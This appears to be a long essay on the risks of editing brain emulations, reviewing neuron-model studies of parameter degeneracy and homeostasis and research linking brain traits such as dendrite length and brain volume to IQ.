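Evolution has taken this kind of step many times. Three billion years ago, no living thing had an eye, a wing or a brain. Ord's explanation is that mutations can produce forms unlike any existing animal, and the environment then tests each small change on the creature that carries it. Most random changes bring no benefit, and lineages with harmful ones tend to die out.

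## A model neuron that fails at the average of working settings

Simulations of a single neuron show that averaging settings that all work can produce one that fails. An engineer who had measured a parameter in many healthy people and needed one value for an emulation could therefore go wrong by taking the average, which looks safe because it always lies inside both the box and the convex hull and has a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

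### How a conductance-based model works

A neuron signals with spikes, which are brief jumps in the voltage across its outer membrane. Ion channels produce the spikes. Sodium channels let positive charge in, which raises the voltage, and potassium channels let it out, which brings the voltage back down. A conductance-based model treats all the channels of one type as a single adjustable conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through them. It then adds up the currents to find how the voltage changes from one moment to the next:

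C dV/dt = −Σ gᵢ oᵢ (V − Eᵢ)

Here V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which the current through channels of type i reverses direction. The fraction of those channels that are open, oᵢ, depends on the voltage and its recent history. Their conductance if all of them were open is gᵢ. It depends on how many of those channels the cell has made, so gᵢ is the value an engineer would edit.

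How the cell fires depends on all its conductances together, because each current changes the voltage, and the voltage opens or closes the other channels. With different conductances, the same equations can produce a cell that stays silent, fires steadily, or fires in bursts separated by pauses.

### The average of 164 working neurons

Modellers often build a neuron from average measurements, because it is hard to measure every conductance in the same cell. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) examined the effects of this practice in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They had reason to worry, because each of three potassium conductances varied roughly three- to fourfold in the same identifiable neuron across 22 crab preparations.

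They simulated 2,000 neurons with five adjustable conductances, one for sodium, one for calcium and three for potassium, and drew every value at random from a fixed range. Then they kept the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst, and treated these as if they were recordings of one cell type from different animals. When they built a neuron with the average conductances of the 164, it fired three spikes per burst.

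Most settings near the average failed too. Golowasch and colleagues built another 500 neurons from random points within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations between the conductances. Only 28 per cent of them fired a single spike, compared with 8 per cent in the original random draw. All 500 settings have small Mahalanobis distances, so a test based on that distance would have rated them as ordinary.

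The average fails because the working settings form an L on a graph with sodium conductance along the bottom and potassium conductance up the side. To fire a second spike in a burst, the cell needs enough sodium conductance to start the spike and enough of one potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first. A cell with too little of either fires only once. The one-spike neurons therefore lie along two arms, one along the bottom, where potassium is low and sodium can be almost anything, and the other up the side, where sodium is low. Their average falls in the space between the arms.

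As a simplified example, suppose the sodium and potassium conductances can each range from 0 to 10, and the cell fires once per burst as long as at least one of them is below 3. A cell with sodium at 1 and potassium at 9 works, and so does one with sodium at 9 and potassium at 1. Their average, with both at 5, is an unseen combination in the middle of the hull, and it fails. Checking each parameter separately would not reveal the problem, because a value of 5 for either conductance works when the other is low.

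The route between two settings also matters. Three of the neurons that Golowasch and colleagues plotted fire once per burst and differ only in their sodium and potassium conductances, which are 400 and 20, 50 and 20, and 50 and 100. An engineer could turn the first neuron into the last by lowering sodium to 50 and then raising potassium to 100, which follows the L around its corner. Raising potassium first would make both conductances high, and the cell would probably fire several spikes. A straight line between the two settings would also leave the L. At its midpoint, sodium is 225 and potassium is 60, and a plotted neuron with almost exactly those values fires more than one spike, although its other conductances also differ. Routes like the one around the corner may be common, since *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) reports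 that earlier work found the working settings of single neurons form a connected region.

A density test, which counts how many known cases lie near a new one, should have done better than the hull here, because few working neurons lie near the average. But it needs measurements of all the conductances in the same cells. When Golowasch and colleagues plotted sodium and potassium conductances separately, the values of each tended to be low, with no sign of two separate groups.

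In the groups that fired two or more spikes per burst, the average neuron fired the same number of spikes as the neurons in its group. Firing three spikes instead of one is also a change of cell type rather than a breakdown, and the harm would depend on how the rest of the circuit responded to the extra spikes. Still, nobody could have predicted from the averages and spreads alone which group would fail. Interpolating between healthy cases can cause a malfunction even though the edit stays within their hull.

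### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The 164 neurons are an example of degeneracy, in which many different parameter settings produce the same normal behaviour. Circuits also show degeneracy. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives muscles in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Its cells fall into three groups that fire repeatedly in a fixed order, so it is easy to tell whether the circuit is working.

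Their model had one neuron for each group and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. They counted a circuit as working if each of 15 measurements of its rhythm, such as cycle length and the duration of each burst, was within 2 SD of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. Of the simulated circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, met this standard.

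The working circuits had little else in common. Between them they used every combination of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from no connection to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. The seventh was almost always weak and never reached the highest strength.

On these figures, a test that checks each parameter separately against its range in the working circuits would exclude only the circuits with the seventh synapse at its highest strength, which are a sixth of the total. About 16.9 million circuits would pass, but only 2.7 per cent of those produce the lobsters' rhythm. The other 97 per cent fail because of how their values are combined, since each value occurs in some working circuit.

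Real animals vary less than these simulated circuits. Prinz and colleagues deliberately chose synapse strengths that ranged from negligible to overwhelming, and Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* critically examines whether a database of models can show how nervous systems are built. Later measurements support wide variation, but not over several orders of magnitude. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, Marder (2023) reports that any given parameter differs two- to sixfold between crabs. The range of parameters in real crabs would therefore be smaller, and a larger share of the circuits within it might work, but that share can't be determined from the simulations.

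### How cells keep their channels in proportion

Conductances vary widely among real neurons, but in many cell types a neuron with a lot of one channel tends to have a lot of certain others. An engineer who copied one channel's conductance from another person's neuron and left the rest unchanged would disrupt the usual proportions between channels.

O'Leary, Williams and colleagues, in *Cell types, network homeostasis and pathological compensation*, show how a cell could maintain the proportions without any record of what they should be. Calcium enters a neuron when it is active, so the average calcium level inside indicates how active the cell has been. In their model, the cell has a target level. When calcium is below the target, the cell makes more of its channels, and when it is above, the cell makes fewer. Each type of channel responds at its own speed, with a time constant τᵢ that is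 larger for slower channels:

dgᵢ/dt ≈ (target − calcium)/τᵢ

Every channel type responds to the same shortfall. If a young cell starts with almost no channels, then by the time it reaches the target each conductance equals the accumulated shortfall divided by its own time constant. The shortfall cancels when one conductance is divided by another:

gᵢ/gⱼ = τⱼ/τᵢ

Two cells of the same type can therefore have very different numbers of channels, but in the same proportions. On a graph of one conductance against another, such cells lie along a straight line through the origin.

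Many settings off that line would also work. In *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules*, O'Leary, Williams and colleagues compared model neurons that regulate themselves with model neurons found by random search. Of 9,370 self-regulating neurons, 8,087 reached their targets. The search tried two million random settings and found 8,638 with similar activity. The self-regulating neurons showed a distinctive pattern of correlations that was mostly missing from the others, so self-regulation had reached only part of the working region. If real neurons behave the same way, a set of values unlike any found in nature could still work, and a joint test based on real people would reject it unnecessarily.

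In measurements, some pairs of conductances rise together, some have one that falls as the other rises, and some seem unrelated. Fyon, Franci and colleagues explain this mixture with two processes in *Dimensionality reduction of neuronal degeneracy reveals two interfering physiological mechanisms* (2024). They generated large sets of working models of a crab stomach neuron and a dopamine-releasing neuron, then looked for the main directions in which the settings varied.

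The largest direction of variation, which accounted for about 40 per cent of the total in both models, was close to multiplying every conductance by the same number. Scaling them up preserves their ratios and the firing pattern, but the cell responds less to input from other cells, because a given input current changes the voltage less when more channels are open. Most of the remaining variation came from changes in the ratios between channels with overlapping effects. Channels that push the voltage the same way can replace each other, so more of one goes with less of the other, while channels with opposite effects have to increase together. Scaling makes all conductances rise together, which hides the trade-offs, so two channels that compensate closely for each other can look unrelated.

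The same analysis shows why it would be hard to edit many neurons at once. Fyon and colleagues calculated how two conductances would have to change to move each cell from steady firing to bursting. Multiplying the conductances by a fixed factor would work for every cell if the cells differed only in scale, and adding a fixed amount would work if they differed only in their ratios. Real cells probably differ in both ways, so no fixed factor or amount works for all of them. Raising one channel's conductance by 20 per cent in every neuron of a region, for example, would affect each neuron's function differently. Fyon and colleagues suggest that living neurons switch to bursting through internal signalling that adjusts the channels until the cell reaches the required activity.

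### Same rhythm, different breaking points

Degeneracy also means that two circuits can behave identically and still differ in what they can withstand. Marder's laboratory has tested this by warming the pyloric circuits of crabs. Warming affects every channel protein, some much more than others. From 7 to 23°C the rhythm speeds up but keeps its pattern in virtually every animal. At higher temperatures it breaks down in ways that differ from crab to crab, as one would expect if each circuit had produced the same rhythm with different conductances.

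In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (2013), Rinberg, Taylor and Marder used drugs to isolate the cells that set the circuit's pace, and found the same divergence. Above 23°C, some sped up, some slowed down, and many stopped. Those that stopped seemed to do so in two distinct ways.

Chemical stress produces similar results. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, exposed 15 stomach preparations to acid and alkali. The rhythm generally held up from pH 6.1 to 8.8 (normal is 7.8). Outside that range, the animals differed. At pH 10.4, one preparation still had a strong rhythm, while another's was slow and weak. The circuit that drives the heart had a different sensitivity, so a result for one circuit did not predict the result for another, even within one species.

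An animal's history can also change its tolerance without any visible sign. Marder describes preparations recorded in several different years, all of which looked normal at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature. By 31°C, those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer, still had robust rhythms. Exposure to high potassium also leaves changes that last for hours and show up only under a further challenge.

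Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, built 100 model circuits with similar rhythms and 34 conductances each. They changed the conductances at random by up to a chosen percentage, ran 1,000 trials at each percentage and counted the trials in which the rhythm persisted. Some circuits tolerated more change than others, but all 100 lost the rhythm more easily from changes to the channels within cells than from changes to the synapses between them. If that held for larger brains, an editor would have more room to adjust connection strengths than channel densities.

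Hidden differences also help explain how two edits that are safe separately can be dangerous together. O'Leary (2018), in *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation*, describes an experiment on peripheral nerves that normally respond to a steady current with a single spike. Neither increasing the sodium conductance nor reducing the potassium conductance changed this response, but doing both made the nerve hyperexcitable, the kind of activity that contributes to chronic pain after nerve damage. Each change had moved the nerve closer to hyperexcitability without affecting its ordinary behaviour. This is a small-scale example of what Yudkowsky feared, that a first change would succeed but leave less room for the second.

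An emulation would overheat only if somebody simulated a fever, but sleep loss, strong emotion, hormones and drugs would also shift many of its parameters at once, provided that its builders had modelled these effects. Prinz and colleagues make a related point about their lobster circuits, which have to keep working while chemical signals alter their neurons and synapses. Adding that requirement could reduce the number of acceptable settings. A calm conversation is therefore a weak test of whether an edited emulation works normally.

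### Readjustment after an edit

One could object that, unlike living neurons, the neurons in Golowasch and colleagues' study had no way to correct themselves. When experimenters cut off the normal signals to a crab's pyloric circuit, the rhythm stops but usually returns over several days, often with different conductances. O'Leary and colleagues reproduced this kind of recovery by giving every neuron in a model of the circuit the calcium rule. Of 507 runs from random starting values, 99.6 per cent developed a stable rhythm with the three groups firing in turn. A disturbance to the pacemaker then stopped the rhythm almost every time, but 93.5 per cent of the circuits recovered.

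An emulation that copied a person's conductances and held them fixed would not recover like this, because it would lack the regulation that kept those conductances workable. Adding one calcium rule per neuron might not be enough. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* (2019) proposes that when neurons lose a particular potassium channel, they respond partly with changes that are specific to that channel and do not depend on the cell's activity.

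Regulation can also cause failures. In one of O'Leary and colleagues' model neurons, deleting a calcium channel made a steadily firing cell fire faster. The cell then reduced its activity to get back to its calcium target and ended up silent. The regulation worked as it should, but without the channel, the calcium target no longer corresponded to the old behaviour. O'Leary's review describes how a change can be harmless at first and become harmful only as the cell compensates. Because compensation takes hours or days, a brief test after an edit could miss any later recovery or damage.

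Until recently, it was unclear why regulation rescues some circuits and not others. The crab needs its neurons to fire in the right order, but a neuron can sense only roughly how active it is, not whether it is firing in the right order relative to its neighbours. Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, used an evolutionary search to produce many simplified pyloric circuits, and then searched for regulation rules that could restore each one after a disturbance. Such rules existed for only some of the circuits. They worked when, among all the settings a circuit could reach, only those with the correct firing order produced the target activity levels. If settings with an incorrect order produced the same average activity, the neurons could all reach their targets while the rhythm was still wrong.

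Under this criterion, regulation could in principle push the averaged neuron, which fired three spikes per burst, back towards one spike if one-spike and three-spike cells had different average calcium levels. If the levels were the same, regulation would leave it firing three. The parts of a mind that matter most to its owner, such as loyalty or good judgement, are much further removed from any single neuron's calcium level than the firing order of a stomach circuit is. There is little reason to assume that regulation that evolved to keep neurons active at the right level would restore those traits after an artificial change.

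Regulation would also tend to undo improvements, as one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out. To make an edit last, an engineer might have to change the target instead of the conductance. In O'Leary and colleagues' model, raising the calcium target generally made cells more active, and it switched one type of cell from bursting to steady firing. The range rule would then need healthy ranges for targets and regulation speeds, which are harder to measure than the conductances they control.

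### From crab circuits to human brains

The argument about averages is geometric and does not depend on crabs. But we cannot learn from the crab work how often such failures would occur in a human brain, because the 28 per cent and 2.7 per cent figures come from particular models, with ranges that the researchers chose.

Mammalian neurons are degenerate. Migliore, Lupascu and colleagues (2018), in *The physiological variability of channel density in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, fitted detailed models to recordings from the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that a few conductances had to stay near fixed values while others could vary widely. This is encouraging for a limited form of the range rule, because it suggests that an engineer could identify the parameters that need tight limits. But the sensitive conductances differed between types of cell. Migliore and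 colleagues also put the conductances from their best model into 16 neurons of different shapes. The fit was acceptable in ten and too poor in the other six. Settings that work well in one neuron can therefore fail in another of the same general kind, which is a warning against assuming that settings can be copied from brain to brain.

Some evidence suggests that mammalian neurons tolerate more change than the simple models do. In *Biological complexity facilitates tuning of the neuronal parameter space* (2023), a realistic model of another hippocampal cell, with many overlapping types of channel, withstood changes to its channels better than versions with fewer types. A simplified emulation could therefore be more fragile than the brain it copies, and an edit that a person would survive might break the model. But a neuron in a human brain must do more than keep up one rhythm. Yang and colleagues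 (2022) combined models with experiments on neurons and found that meeting several requirements at once, such as a suitable firing rate and efficient use of energy, narrows the choice of conductances.

There is less direct evidence from people, but it supports the same conclusion. O'Leary's review discusses a genetic study of people with epilepsy and healthy volunteers. Many of the healthy volunteers carried damaging mutations in ion-channel genes, sometimes several each, and the variants in the two groups overlapped heavily. Checking a person's channel variants one at a time would therefore have been a poor way to predict whether they had seizures. The study also included simulations of neurons with several altered channels, in which reducing more than one current was sometimes less harmful than reducing one. According to Stolting and Beer, networks of human neurons grown from stem cells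 also regulate their activity. *Genetic Convergence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* (2026) warns that compensation for a faulty channel can bring average activity partly back to normal while disturbing the circuit in other ways.

Bad settings could do less harm in a human brain than in a crab, or more. A crab has a single lateral pyloric neuron, and if it misfires, the pyloric rhythm suffers. A human brain has huge numbers of similar cells, so one neuron with bad settings would probably not matter. But an engineer would rarely edit just one neuron. A change to a whole class of cells could make millions of them err in the same way, so having many of them would give no protection.

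Marder speculates that people prone to seizures, and perhaps people with post-traumatic stress disorder, have circuits that are closer to failing than other people's but look normal until something stresses them. Heat brings on symptoms in many people with epilepsy or multiple sclerosis at temperatures that most healthy people tolerate. If she is right, healthy brains differ greatly in how much disturbance they can withstand, and an edit that is safe in one healthy person could make another's circuits fail.

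She also gives an example of how averages can mislead in brain scans. If a study's average results show two active areas, some participants may have used one area and the rest the other. An engineer who copied the average would give an emulation a pattern of activity that none of those people had.

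## Copying the brain traits of exceptional thinkers

To make an emulation cleverer without leaving the healthy range, an engineer could copy the brain traits of exceptional thinkers, but hardly anyone has measured their brains. Researchers have mostly looked for brain features that correlate with higher test scores in ordinary volunteers or hospital patients. The correlations are weak in the large studies, and the strong ones come from a few dozen surgical patients.

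The engineer would also have to turn each trait into something that an emulation contains. Brain volume has the most evidence behind it, but it could not be changed directly, because it results from the number of cells, how far they branch and how much insulation and fluid lies between them. An emulation built from a wiring diagram might have no volume at all. To copy a larger brain, the engineer would have to choose between adding neurons, lengthening their branches and strengthening the connections between regions. A scan that shows only total size does not reveal which of these helped the person scanned. Measurements of single cells are closer to what an engineer could edit.

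### Large, fast neurons

Surgeons treating epilepsy or a tumour deep in the brain sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach the diseased area. For *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (2018), Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues collected this healthy tissue from the temporal lobes of 46 patients who had taken an IQ test shortly before surgery. They studied pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and especially their dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals from other cells.

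The researchers traced the complete dendrites of 72 neurons from 25 patients. Total dendrite length correlated with IQ at 0.51, and the number of branch points at 0.46. They also recorded spikes from 129 neurons in 31 patients and measured how fast the voltage rose at the start of each spike. When a cell fired 20 to 40 times a second, the speed of this rise correlated with IQ at 0.46. Spikes become slower when a neuron fires repeatedly, and they slowed more in patients with lower IQs. Among patients with an IQ below 100, the speed fell to 74 per cent of its initial value, compared with 84 per cent among those above 100.

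Computer models of the 72 neurons suggest why neurons with larger dendrites have faster spikes. Larger dendrites draw more current away from where a spike starts, which makes the voltage there change faster. A neuron with faster spikes can time them to faster changes in its input. The largest model neurons could track inputs that fluctuated 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones could track about 200. The models show how dendrite length could affect a neuron's signalling, but not whether better signalling in single cells raises IQ.

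In *Expansion of cortical layers 2 and 3 in human left temporal cortex*, Heyer, Wilbers and colleagues from the same laboratory measured individual layers of the cortex under a microscope. In 16 patients, the thickness of layers 2 and 3 on the left side accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in verbal IQ, a correlation of about 0.8. In 15 patients with tissue from the right side, there was no significant link. Thicker layers contained larger neurons, spaced further apart. The peer-reviewed version, *Verbal and General IQ Associate with Supragranular Layer Thickness and Cell Properties* (2022), also links thickness to general IQ.

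These correlations are very uncertain. With 25 patients, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.75. The typical patient contributed only two traced neurons, out of billions. The two studies also probably share many patients, since one traced 72 neurons from 25 people and the other 71 from 25, so the follow-up is not an independent check.

Illness may also have influenced the results. All but five of the 46 patients in the first study took drugs for epilepsy, and a severe disease could lower test scores and stunt neurons. Goriounova and colleagues found no correlation between their measurements and the patients' disease history, but a sample this small could easily miss one. Lenz, Kruse and colleagues (2024) report in *Clinical parameters affect the structure and function of superficial pyramidal neurons* that patients' clinical circumstances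 do affect neurons of this kind. A recent review, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, calls differences between patients and between surgical sites a major challenge for all such work.

None of the patients was an exceptional thinker. IQs in the first study averaged about 90, only three people scored above 115, and the highest score was 125. Heyer and colleagues compared patients with high and low verbal IQ, and counted scores above 90 as high. An engineer who wanted to use these results to reproduce the dendrites of a great mathematician would have to assume that the same linear trend continues at higher IQs.

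### Brain size and wiring in large samples

There is much better evidence that people with larger brains tend to score higher. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. They repeated the analysis with many choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The most extreme choices gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable ones gave 0.26 or less.

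In *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) tested the link between brain size and intelligence in 13,608 British adults from UK Biobank, a large health study, using an analysis plan they had published in advance. After allowing for age, sex, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume went with a score 0.14 SD higher, or about 2 IQ points. Their test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a later analysis with more tests, which found a similar correlation of 0.276 among 18,426 UK Biobank participants.

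The first brain-scan study of brain size and intelligence, with 40 college students, found a correlation of 0.51. As Nave and colleagues recount, the estimate fell as samples grew, and it is now about half as large. Goriounova and colleagues found the same correlation of 0.51 for dendrite length, and that figure could fall in the same way.

*Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of the cortex are associated with general cognitive ability, the factor that scores on different mental tests have in common. The study combined three groups of mostly middle-aged and older adults, 38,379 people in all, and compared volume, area, thickness and two measures of folding at almost 300,000 points on the surface of the cortex. The associations ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so no single point was strongly associated with ability, and at some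 points a higher value went with lower ability. These results cast doubt on the correlation of 0.8 from 16 patients. Brain scans measure thickness less precisely than a microscope does, and they cannot isolate layers 2 and 3. But if one patch of cortex predicted ability that well in the general population, a study of this size should still have found a stronger association there.

Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, did the same for the brain's long-range wiring in 38,824 people. They used scans that track the movement of water along nerve fibres and counted the pathways a computer could trace between 85 regions. Measures based on these counts had a typical link of 0.18 with general ability. The 818 individual connections had much weaker links, averaging 0.03, and the relevant connections were spread over the whole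 brain.

Much of the wiring result seems to reflect brain size. The number of traced pathways correlated with total brain volume at 0.80. When Buchanan and colleagues adjusted the counts for the volume of each region, the average link for a region fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They think this reflects the greater wiring capacity of larger brains rather than measurement error, and they consider the adjustment imperfect. An engineer who enlarges a brain should not expect a separate, equally large gain from adding the connections that normally come with the extra size.

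### Larger cells and sparser tissue

One well-known study seems to show the opposite of what the surgical work found. For *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences* (2018), Genç, Fraenz and colleagues scanned 259 healthy adults in Germany and checked the results in 498 Americans. They used the movement of water in the cortex to estimate the density of neurites, meaning dendrites and axons (the fibres that carry signals away from a cell), and how widely these fibres fan out. People with denser fibres scored slightly lower on reasoning tests, with correlations of −0.13 in the first group and −0.10 in the second. Wider fanning also went with lower scores (−0.21 and −0.15), while larger cortical volume went with higher scores, as it usually does (0.20 and 0.19).

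The two sets of measurements could both be right, because dendrite density depends on how closely the cells are packed as well as on their size. Suppose a high scorer's cortex has 20 per cent fewer neurons per cubic millimetre, and each neuron has 10 per cent more dendrite. Each cubic millimetre then contains 0.8 × 1.1, or 88 per cent, of the usual length of dendrite, even though every cell is larger. Heyer and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, in which a thicker layer 3 had about as many neurons as a thinner one, spread through more space. But if each neuron in the example had 25 per cent more dendrite, the density would not change, and none of these studies measured both quantities in the same people.

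The explanations are harder to reconcile. Genç and colleagues suggest that clever people have smaller, less branched dendrites because their brains have pruned more unnecessary connections. Goriounova and colleagues counted more branches in the neurons of patients with higher scores. The studies examined different brain areas and used different tests, so each explanation could hold in different areas. The scans are also indirect. *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores* notes that fluid next to the cortex contaminates the signal and that grey matter's complex structure makes cells hard to detect with it. I would therefore trust the branch counts over the scans, but only for the cells counted, which were very few.

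According to *Of mice and men*, human pyramidal cells are much more thinly spread than those of mice but form more complex networks, apparently because of how their dendrites are arranged. This comparison between species does not show how one person differs from another. An engineer trying to copy intelligent people would add dendritic branches if they followed the surgical studies, but delete connections if they followed the pruning explanation.

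### What a copied trait would add

Suppose that a parameter correlates 0.2 with test scores and that the whole link is causal, so that changing the parameter changes the score by the amount the correlation predicts. Raising the parameter by 2 SD would then raise the score by 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 SD. The SD of an IQ test is 15 points, so the gain would be 6 points. In general:

gain in IQ points = 15 × r × d

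where r is the correlation and d is the size of the change in SD.

Copying an exceptional thinker would usually achieve less than this, because exceptional thinkers are not especially unusual in any one parameter. Someone with an IQ of 145 is 3 SD above the mean in IQ. If a parameter's correlation with IQ is 0.2, people with that IQ average only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 SD above the mean in the parameter. An average person who matched them in it would gain 15 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.8 IQ points, which is 4 per cent of the 45-point gap. Copying one parameter closes r² of the gap, because the calculation multiplies by the correlation, r, twice.

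The table applies both calculations to the measured traits. The figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that every link is fully causal and stays linear up to an IQ of 145. The change is a reduction for the two measures from Genç and colleagues.

| Trait | Study | People | Correlation | Points from a 2 SD change | Points from matching the average person with an IQ of 145 |
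|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of left temporal layers 2 and 3 (verbal IQ) | Heyer and colleagues | 16 | 0.81 | 24 | 30 |
| Dendrite length | Goriounova and colleagues | 25 | 0.51 | 15 | 12 |
| Spike speed during repeated firing | Goriounova and colleagues | 31 | 0.46 | 14 | 10 |
| Brain volume | Pietschnig and colleagues | over 26,000 | 0.24 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Brain volume | Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 6 | 1.6 |
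| Fanning of neurites | Genç and colleagues | 259 and 498 | −0.21 and −0.15 | 6 and 4.5 | 2 and 1 |
| Neurite density | Genç and colleagues | 259 and 498 | −0.13 and −0.10 | 4 and 3 | 0.8 and 0.5 |

All the large gains come from the smallest samples. If the estimates from the large samples are typical, copying one trait from a very clever person would make a difference too small for the recipient to notice.

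An engineer also could not get a large gain by pushing one trait much further. At 0.14 SD per 100 cubic centimetres, raising an average person's IQ to 140 through volume alone would take about 1,900 extra cubic centimetres, which is more than the volume of a whole brain. The linear relationship probably does not hold that far either. In the data of Nave and colleagues, the link between volume and scores seems to weaken or vanish at the extremes, which is where exceptional thinkers would be.

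### Einstein's brain

We can learn little about exceptional people from averages, so one alternative is to examine a single genius. When Albert Einstein died in 1955, the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain, cut most of it into about 240 blocks and later gave pieces to researchers. The brain weighed an unremarkable 1,230 grams. In 1985 Marian Diamond and colleagues compared four small areas of it with the same areas in 11 other men. In one area, towards the back of the left side, Einstein had fewer neurons per glial cell, a type of supporting cell. Britt Anderson and Harvey reported in 1996 that part of his frontal cortex was thinner than in five comparison brains, with more tightly packed neurons. In 1999 Sandra Witelson and colleagues found that his parietal lobes, which help with spatial reasoning, were about 15 per cent wider than other men's.

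Any of these features might have helped Einstein do physics, but researchers cannot tell from one brain which did, or whether any did. Everyone's brain is unusual in some ways. Out of 100 independent features, a typical person would fall outside the middle 95 per cent of people on about five, and those five need not explain any of that person's abilities. To learn whether one of Einstein's features mattered, researchers would need to study many people with similar ability and find that they had the feature more often than others did.

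Einstein's frontal cortex was thin and densely packed, whereas Heyer and colleagues associate high verbal IQ with thick, sparse layers. These findings come from different parts of the brain, so they don't contradict each other, but copying both would combine traits from different people on very little evidence.

A single brain shows that a particular set of trait values can occur together in a healthy mind. Einstein functioned very well, so parietal lobes as wide as his are possible in a healthy mind, at least when the other brain traits also match his. This helps decide whether a trait value lies in the healthy range, but it doesn't show that the value causes genius.

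### From differences between people to a change in one person

The arithmetic so far has treated every correlation as causal, but some may not be. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet a typist who speeds up makes more. The difference between typists reflects years of practice, which improves both speed and accuracy, and forcing someone to type faster doesn't supply that practice.

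Brain traits could be misleading in the same way. A well-fed child at a good school might grow a larger brain and also learn to do better on tests, without the larger brain causing the better scores. Thinking can also change the brain, so some of the link may exist because ability affects anatomy. Nave and colleagues accounted for more of these possibilities than earlier studies had, but say they cannot rule them out.

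The men's brains in their sample were larger than the women's by about 1.2 SD. If brain volume predicted scores between the sexes as it does between individuals, the men would have scored about 3.5 IQ points higher, but the differences on the cognitive tests were tiny. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of structure, function and connectivity, such as women's thicker cortex, compensate for the difference in size. An engineer who enlarged a woman's emulated brain to the male average would be adding volume to a brain that may already compensate for its smaller size.

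Following the same people over time would be more informative. *The neural determinants of age-related changes in fluid intelligence* used data from UK Biobank participants, some of whom took the reasoning test two or three times. People with more grey matter had higher average scores, but the researchers could not detect reliable differences in how people's scores changed, probably because of the test. Average scores rose on repeated testing, although this ability normally declines with age. The study therefore did not show what happens to a person's score when their brain changes.

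Genetics offers a better way to test for cause. Parents pass on gene variants largely at random, so variants that enlarge part of the brain act like a natural experiment, provided they do not affect intelligence by some other route. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* uses this method to test whether the structure of the cortex affects intelligence and whether intelligence affects that structure. But even a clear effect of structure on intelligence would not show that an edit would work, because the variants act from conception and the edit would come decades later.

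That delay could matter a great deal, because a child who grows longer dendrites forms synapses along them over many years of experience, and the cells adjust their ion channels as they grow. If an engineer lengthened the dendrites of an adult emulation, the new branches would have no synapses. Leaving them bare would add membrane without adding information, and would probably change how easily the cell fired. To fill them, the engineer would have to decide which of billions of other neurons to connect to each branch, and how strongly. In a person with naturally long dendrites, those connections depend on what that person experienced and learned.

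As a brain matures, pruning removes about half its synaptic density. Genç and colleagues stress that this loss depends on activity. The brain keeps or removes connections according to how it uses them. An engineer could match a high scorer's density by deleting connections at random, but this would resemble brain damage more than maturation, and it might erase memories and skills that should have been kept.

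An emulation that could still learn might recover from some of these changes and eventually use the new capacity. That would take a long period of learning, and the person could lose an unknown amount of what they already knew.

### One trait, a bundle or the whole person

Copying one trait preserves most of the original person but offers little benefit. It also leaves out whatever normally accompanies that trait. For example, lengthening the dendrites changes the neuron's shape, and Migliore and colleagues found that ion channel settings that suit one shape can fail in another.

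An engineer could instead copy a correlated bundle, a group of traits that occur together in high scorers. In principle, this could raise scores much further while keeping each trait within the human range. Suppose 25 independent parameters each correlated 0.2 with test scores and every link was causal. Each would account for 4 per cent of the variation in scores, so together they would account for all of it. An average person could then gain 45 IQ points by moving each parameter 0.6 SD in the right direction. About 27 per cent of people are at least that far from average in that direction on any given parameter, so no single edit would look unusual. Achieving the same gain with one parameter would mean moving it 15 SD, far beyond anyone who has ever lived. The combination of small changes would be about as rare as an IQ of 145 or higher, which about one person in 740 has.

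Nobody knows 25 such parameters. Genç and colleagues predicted scores from ten variables together, including cortical volume and the measures of fibre density and fanning. These variables accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in the German group and 8 per cent in the American one. By the same arithmetic, matching the typical person with an IQ of 145 on all ten would close 14 or 8 per cent of the gap, a gain of about 6 or 4 points. Two of the ten were age and sex, which the engineer would presumably not change.

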